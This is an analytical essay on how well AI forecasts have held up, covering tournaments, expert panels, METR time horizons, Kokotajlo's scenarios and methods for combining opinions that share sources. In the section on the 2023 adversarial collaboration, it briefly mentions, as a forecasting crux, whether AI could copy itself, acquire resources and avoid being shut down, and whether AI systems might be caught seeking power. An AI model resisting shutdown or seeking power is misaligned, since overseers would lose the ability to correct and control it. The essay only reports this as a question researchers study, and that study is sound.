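Enough time has passed to check many forecasts about AI. People who expect rapid progress often argue that they have been right so far, and that doubters should therefore take their predictions about the next few years more seriously. The best evidence comes from tournaments and surveys that recorded forecasts in advance, because forecasters and their admirers tend to forget the predictions that were wrong.

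### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next the organisers mixed the two groups, and finally showed each team another team's forecasts and arguments.

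The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. On long-run questions, such as those about 2100, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because the outcomes would be known too late to award prizes for accuracy. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The two groups barely changed their forecasts during these months of discussion. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. This suggests that they didn't disagree only because each had missed the other's arguments. It doesn't make either group an echo chamber, because people can hear an argument, trust the person who makes it and still find it weak.

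By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
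| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts were less wrong, but answering 50% to all four questions would have been much more accurate than their forecasts.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI must therefore have been offset on other topics, such as climate, where superforecasters were closer on two questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide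 from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected technology to improve faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. People who spend their careers on a technology may expect more from it, which would make them seem insightful when it advances quickly. This is only a possibility, because the AI and climate experts were different people, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the table.

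The typical participant also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

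Accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, so the people who feared AI most predicted the next three years about as well as everyone else. However, the tournament had too few questions about AI to rule out a modest relationship between AI forecasting skill and views on AI risk.

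### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

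The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. In 408 comparisons between them, 32 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to be evidence against the idea that people in the AI industry have unusually high expectations, but only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to show what staff there believe. Several heads of those companies predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel did.

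The institute misreported one of its first results. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest of three to reality. The answers therefore don't measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is, and a scenario can be the closest match without coming true. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%. After critics on the EA Forum pointed this out, the institute changed its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario.

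The panel's AGI question is also about future opinions. In April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

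The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and expected it in 2047. The institute's headline gave the experts' median as 2050 without the condition that it happens at all. Treated as one person's forecast, the experts' median answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

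Asking when panelists will agree that AGI has arrived removes the need to appoint a judge. But each expert then has to predict her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. If she expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it, she should answer 2040. AI researchers have sometimes been bad at predicting their colleagues' opinions.

Panelists' forecasts of AI's importance rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in those nine months, although it had barely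 narrowed during the four months of the tournament. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

### Scoring the panel

Two of the panel's forecasts already look too low. One concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's answers from August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of them by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

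AI took about a year. In September 2026, a computer-checked AI proof settled one of the problems, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the second proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

Events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time, so one such event doesn't prove that the experts forecast badly. Several forecasters also gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and the award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. The 20% forecast for 2030 is therefore a fairer test than the 10% for 2027, and it was also low.

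The reasons given for the low forecasts held up worse than the forecasts themselves. Many of these panelists argued that current language models couldn't do such work, which would take entirely new designs. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but that record was little guide to AI's prospects if AI was about to become much better at mathematics. Optimists often cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored this claim or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement, which turned out to be a mistake. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030.

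The other forecast was about METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete. In spring 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon that any AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

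Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was roughly the average rate since 2019, but Williams, citing METR, gives a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. The experts seem to have continued the old trend after a faster one had replaced it.

The final figure will almost certainly be higher than they predicted. In June, METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally outperformed an early Mythos Preview, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

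That makes the size of the panel's error uncertain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had been using. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so scoring forecasters on the rate of growth is safer than scoring them on the number of hours.

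The panel's earlier forecast on hard programming problems, where the median expert had predicted 14% for 2026, was wrong by only about three problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which soon beat the forecast, had solved five out of 15, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's article. The commenter added that earlier models had between them already solved three.

### Forecasters with short timelines

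People who expect AGI soon have also made forecasts that anyone can now check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted developments in 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most had heard about the survey from its organisers on X or in a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

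| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems from real projects (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
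| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks and didn't always err in the same direction. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they thought companies would train their models specifically for it. They also expected the public to become much more worried than it did. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion.

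Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This comparison is a more direct test of short timelines than the survey's overall score.

Some well-informed people expected 2025 to go faster than it did. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that AI would reach an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by about August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jump he had thought possible. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further and wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

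Other forecasters underestimated progress in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new Claude model, up from about 5 for its predecessor. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100, though she doubted that METR could still measure a horizon that long. Cotra had come third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey and worked at METR by the time she wrote this, so a good record and expert colleagues did not prevent her from underestimating progress.

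### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that starts in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", but then lists things he got wrong.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the forecast's chapters for 2022 to 2024: 19 were completely right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. (The published column totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, which is normal as a forecast looks further ahead.

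The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were almost certain to come true. Others were impressively specific, such as an estimate of how much computation the largest training run would use by 2024.

Kokotajlo reviewed the whole scenario in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen that developers would turn text predictors into chatbots, then let them make notes to themselves, then combine several so that they could check one another's work. He had also predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

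He had expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. AI propaganda was also less widespread than he had feared, as far as anyone can tell, and political groups didn't retreat to separate versions of the internet. But he sometimes underestimated AI's effect on society. He predicted that interest in chatbots would start to fade in 2024, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to them regularly in 2026. By his account, billions already do. The grader thought his technical predictions were generally more accurate than his social ones, and that he had underestimated AI's capabilities.

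### Whether the record vindicates insiders

Williams is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour those who expect it over many of their critics. He points to the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning Olympiad gold, and to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He is comparing a group's average with one person who became well known partly because he was right. If 64 people each answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all six right, and people would remember that one. Kokotajlo's predictions were far more detailed than coin tosses, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But nobody has graded all the AI scenarios from 2021 in the same way, including the forgotten ones.

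Kokotajlo's predictions after people had noticed him are a better test. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI takes over most AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors later moved their forecasts to later dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. After that, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the implied contribution from AI "very unexpected" and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI to surpass teams of the best human researchers in 2027.

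The scenario's authors deserve credit for publishing each change to their forecast. But if 2027 turns out to be right, their admirers may forget that they had moved away from that date, and if it turns out to be wrong, they can point to the later dates. A fair score would count every forecast they published, weighted by how long each one stood.

The tournament also offers less evidence than it seems to, because its four AI questions weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models and their mathematical abilities improved, so someone who foresaw that development would have done well on every question. The four results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters' if the questions were independent, but only two to four times as likely if the results amount to a single surprise.

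Few of the forecasters in this record were insiders. The tournament's AI experts were not a sample of company staff, only 20 of the panel's experts worked at the five leading companies, and most respondents to the 2025 survey were early in their careers. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario before he joined OpenAI, based on technology that was already public. His success suggests that careful reasoning about trends helps, but it isn't evidence about whether seeing unreleased models does. To test that, someone would have to compare company staff with equally skilled outsiders on the same questions.

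Most of the successful forecasts were also about tests, which may be a poor guide to how useful AI is at work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, though two of them lead its index of benchmark scores.

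*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with company data on real research work. The extrapolation put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's central estimates from the company data were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. This gap probably exaggerates how much worse models do on real work. If more than a fifth of real tasks are impossible or too badly described to finish, no model could reach 80% at any length. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain entirely by these problems, and it means that someone could forecast benchmarks perfectly and still be badly wrong about office work. Forecasts can also be too low, as they were for revenue, where even enthusiasts expected AI companies to earn about half of what they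 did.

Williams describes a worldview in which AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He thinks AI is heading where believers in this view say it is, and that the best sceptical arguments show at most that each step will be slower or smaller than they expect. He also accepts that the believers might be right about speed, and that governments should take this possibility seriously.

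The record supports him on direction, but on speed it poses problems for both sides. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores more often than they have overestimated them, so sceptics can't justify a slow forecast by claiming that enthusiasts always exaggerate. They need evidence that fast progress on tests won't carry over to research and ordinary work. Hong and Naam supply some evidence that it hasn't yet, but a gap between test scores and practical work in late 2026 doesn't show how long that gap will last. For believers, correct forecasts of mathematics scores are little evidence that superintelligence would transform the economy in a few years, and no forecast of that has come due.

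The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by 99 to 91.

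## How forecasters can correct for shared sources

People who need an AI timeline before the tournament's next results are due in 2030 can at least avoid counting the same evidence several times. Most methods for doing this take little effort, but they correct different mistakes, so a group that picks the wrong one may gain nothing.

### Private estimates and the Delphi method

The simplest remedy is for everyone to write down a forecast before anyone speaks, which takes five minutes with slips of paper. This prevents cascades, because the first two speakers can't settle the answer for everyone else.

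In the Delphi method, forecasters answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the forecasts and the reasons for them, and the forecasters can revise their answers. Since nobody knows who wrote what, an argument from a chief executive gets no more credit than the same argument from a student. Forecasters can also share information that the others lack, which they couldn't do if the group simply averaged its first answers.

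But anonymous forecasters can still drift towards the average. The Zurich students studied by Lorenz and colleagues did this even though they saw only one another's numbers, and their groups didn't become significantly more accurate. A coordinator should therefore keep the first forecasts and publish them next to the last ones. If the spread shrank from 30 years to 5 and nobody offered new evidence, the agreement is no reason for extra confidence.

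Neither method helps much if the forecasters have already relied on the same source. If ten forecasters all took their dates from *AI 2027* the week before, their estimates can amount to little more than one opinion, even if they write them down without conferring.

### Weighing groups instead of counting heads

Suppose 100 people forecast when AGI will arrive. Ninety take their date, 2030, from the same report. The other ten each worked on the question separately, and their dates average 2045. The average of all 100 is 2031.5 and the median is 2030, so the ten have almost no influence.

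Averaging within each group and then averaging the two results gives 2037.5. The report's weight no longer depends on how many forecasters rely on it, but each group gets half the weight regardless of how good its evidence is. If the report is as reliable as *k* independent forecasters, and its errors are unrelated to those of the ten forecasters, its weight should be *k* ÷ (*k* + 10).

| Independent forecasters the report is worth | Weight on the report | Combined date |
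|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2043.6 |
| 4 | 29% | 2040.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 2037.5 |
| 90 | 90% | 2031.5 |

Averaging within groups first is therefore exactly right only if the report is as informative as ten people who worked out the answer independently. For the plain average to be right, the report would have to be as informative as ninety such people, which is a lot to assume about any report on AGI.

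The ninety may also have private information. If each of them had averaged the report's estimate with their own independent guess, and the report were no more accurate than one such guess, the average of their forecasts would be about as accurate as that of four independent forecasters. Counting them as one person would discard their private information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that nobody can separate shared from private information using the forecasts alone, since any weight given to a forecast applies to both.

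Averages also give too little weight to private evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together the two pieces justify 84%, but the average of their forecasts is only 70%. If both had found the same piece, 70% would be correct, which is why averages can work well when people share most of their information.

Sorting people into groups can give some of them too much weight. One crank who predicts the year 2300 could form a group of one and get as much weight as a group of many people. The organiser also has to decide who belongs together, and could favour her own camp by splitting it into five supposedly independent groups.

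*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) avoids the sorting by asking everyone for two numbers, their own forecast and a guess at other people's. Guesses about others should rest mainly on what everyone knows, so if the forecasts differ from the guesses on average, the difference shows which way the private evidence points. The method then moves the estimate further in that direction:

corrected forecast = 3 × average forecast − 2 × average guess about others

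If the forecasts average 2038 and the guesses average 2035, the formula gives 2044. But it also doubles any mistake in the guesses. In the survey of AI researchers by Dreksler and colleagues, the median chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 was 25%, and the average guess about colleagues' answers was 44%. The formula turns these into −13%. Part of the problem is that the 25% is a median and the formula is meant for averages, but poor guesses are probably the larger problem.

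### Tracing opinions to their evidence

Asking people for the reasons behind their forecasts can reveal overlap in their information that isn't apparent from the forecasts alone. In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen and Fine describe a market-based method that identifies what several members of a small group know in common and subtracts it before combining their predictions. The method assumes that people can tell which of their information is private.

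A reader can make a similar correction by hand. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, then reads five posts arguing that it will. Each post seems to offer evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If she treats the posts as five independent pieces of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 32 and reaches 89%. But if four of the posts rest on METR's time-horizon trend and the fifth on something unrelated, she has only two pieces of evidence and should stop at 50%. Most of the students Enke and Zimmermann tested could correct for overlap once they noticed it, so listing the source behind each post may prevent much of the error.

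The list will be incomplete, because people forget where their opinions came from and their sources drew on other sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are independent methods, so their common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. Using several methods protects against a mistake in any one calculation. But the methods are less independent than they look, because traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and everyone who answered a survey in 2023 had heard of ChatGPT.

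### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If two camps disagree because each lacks the other's evidence, sharing that evidence should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The collaboration followed the institute's persuasion tournament and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

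The 22 participants came from two camps. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views.

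The concerned and sceptical participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. This slight convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

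The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's forecasts) and tested 33, most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The concerned camp's other top questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. AI's near-term effect on the economy, which people often argue about, was a weak crux.

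The figure is small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 1% without contradicting herself, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even if she did reach 1%, that tenfold increase would narrow the gap by less than one percentage point.

The camps agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned camp 40%. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly,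 while the concerned camp started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

Missing information doesn't seem to be the main cause of this disagreement, because each camp could list the other's best arguments much as the other camp would have. Distrust doesn't explain it well either, since 13 of the 22 said they were satisfied with the other camp and only four said they were dissatisfied. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces the dispute about existential risk to different beliefs about causes.

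But the experiment was small, and its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, who may be unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics also got extra reading in favour of concern and question sessions with AI risk experts, so the experiment tested whether sceptics had missed the case for worry better than it tested whether worried people had missed the case against it. The dispute was about catastrophe rather than the pace of progress, and someone who expects slow progress because he hasn't tried a recent model may still change his mind quickly after trying one.

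For each camp, one highly informative question was whether peers in that camp would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but if ten members of a camp change their minds because one respected colleague did, an outsider may mistakenly count eleven people who found the new evidence convincing.

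### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority has the best evidence and is outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that gets more support than people predicted.

For example, most people who don't know the capital of Pennsylvania say it is Philadelphia because they have heard of it, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% would vote for Philadelphia if it weren't the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these figures but aren't sure which case is real will predict a vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, less than predicted, so the rule correctly rejects Philadelphia.

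Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It has a weaker record on future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested it on sport and elections in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Forecasters and events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
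|---|---|---|
| Students, American football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, 2018 US elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Mostly basketball and betting fans, basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped a little when the forecasters knew the subject, and it did worst compared with the vote when they only claimed to know it. The statistical forecasts on the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies.

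The 2022 metasurvey of NLP researchers included both kinds of question. On its statement about scaling, 17% of respondents agreed, though they had predicted 47%. Disagreement was therefore more common than predicted (83% against 53%), so the rule picks the sceptical answer, as does a simple majority vote. If many respondents guessed the middle band because they had no idea, the rule was almost bound to match the majority, since Prelec and colleagues note that such guesses push its result in that direction.

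The rule is more useful where the vote was close. Exactly half of respondents thought that some important problems would require structures from linguistic theory, but they predicted that only 38% would think so. The rule therefore breaks the tie in favour of yes, which is another answer that casts doubt on scaling. A related question will be easier to check. Michael and colleagues asked whether at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific findings of the past 50 years in linguistics or cognitive science. More respondents said yes (61%) than they had predicted, so the rule gives the same answer as the majority.

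Progress since 2022 seems to count against the sceptical answer on scaling. Language models have helped to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and some now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. But these models also rely on techniques developed after the survey, and the survey's statement covers the whole century, so the question is still open. Even a settled answer to this one question couldn't validate or discredit the rule.

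The example shows where the rule could fail in AI. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule gives the best answer based on the respondents' evidence, which they warn may be incomplete or misleading. In mid-2022, nobody had seen how much better far larger models would be, and researchers with early evidence from unreleased models would have been a small part of the sample. The rule also penalises opinions that get a lot of publicity. If enthusiasts post about scaling constantly, people will overestimate how many colleagues agree, and this will count against scaling under the rule whether or not the enthusiasts are right.

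### AI forecasters as an outside check

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with added software that searches for evidence and returns a probability. It has no colleagues and owns no shares in an AI company, so it might seem an ideal outsider. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on the same new questions. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, which was far from significant and down from 20 in the spring of 2025.

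AI forecasts can also add information to human ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than prediction markets on 1,610 questions. Its forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market's alone, so the two can't have made all the same mistakes.

But AI models learned from human-written texts, and for AI timelines those texts probably include the same surveys, forum arguments and scenarios that human forecasters read. Spiro compared the topics on which three models and the Metaculus community tended to overestimate or underestimate probabilities. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned human biases. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

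Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. At the error correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found, ten models would be about as informative as 1.3 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, so someone who consults only the best models may get the least variety. But adding weaker models can make a forecast less accurate. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

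Some AI forecasters may mostly be repeating the crowd. ForecastBench's prompts can include the current prediction-market price, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 returned exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the figure comes from ForecastBench's own team. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, where answering 50% to every question would score 50. The superforecasters also saw the prices, but their median forecast was one of only two entries that showed any sign of improving on them.

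A user could run a similar test on an AI timeline by asking the model for it twice, once with web search and once with only raw data, such as test scores and spending on chips. If access to popular forecasts moves the date by ten years, the model is largely repeating them. An unchanged date wouldn't rule this out, because the model may have learned those forecasts in training.

Nobody has much evidence about how well AI forecasters predict distant or unprecedented events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking two systems how likely a US-China treaty to slow AI was, a cause his movement has put a lot of money into. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided the systems weren't good at this kind of question, and admitted it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their answers conflicted with his worldview. His reason is fair,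 but it would apply equally to an answer he liked. Forecasters who want a real check on their views should decide how much weight to give the AI's answer before seeing it.

### Forming a timeline from other people's opinions

A reader who has to rely on other people's timelines could proceed as follows.

1. Define the event and choose a year, such as AI that can do nearly all office work by the end of 2035. Write down your own probability before reading further. Probabilities for a fixed year are easier to combine than dates, because some people will say "never".
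2. Collect forecasts of that event from several camps, including at least one capable person you would normally ignore. Ask what each forecast rests on, and whose opinion the person borrowed.
3. Group the forecasts by their main source. Suppose you have twelve. Seven people rely on METR's trend and average 70%, three rely on one survey and average 20%, and two worked separately and say 40% and 30%. The plain average is 52%.
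4. Weight each group by how many independent forecasters you think its evidence is worth. If every source counts once, including the two people who worked alone, the answer is 40%. If METR's trend is worth three independent forecasters, it is 50%. When the answer depends heavily on one weight, spend your time checking that source instead of collecting more opinions.
5. Ask an AI forecaster, and count all the AI models you consult as one more opinion at most. If its answer is far from yours, look for the evidence behind the difference before moving.
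6. Give your answer as a range, here perhaps 40–50%, and note which results in the next year would change it. If you publish it, name the sources you relied on, so that the next reader doesn't count your forecast as independent evidence.
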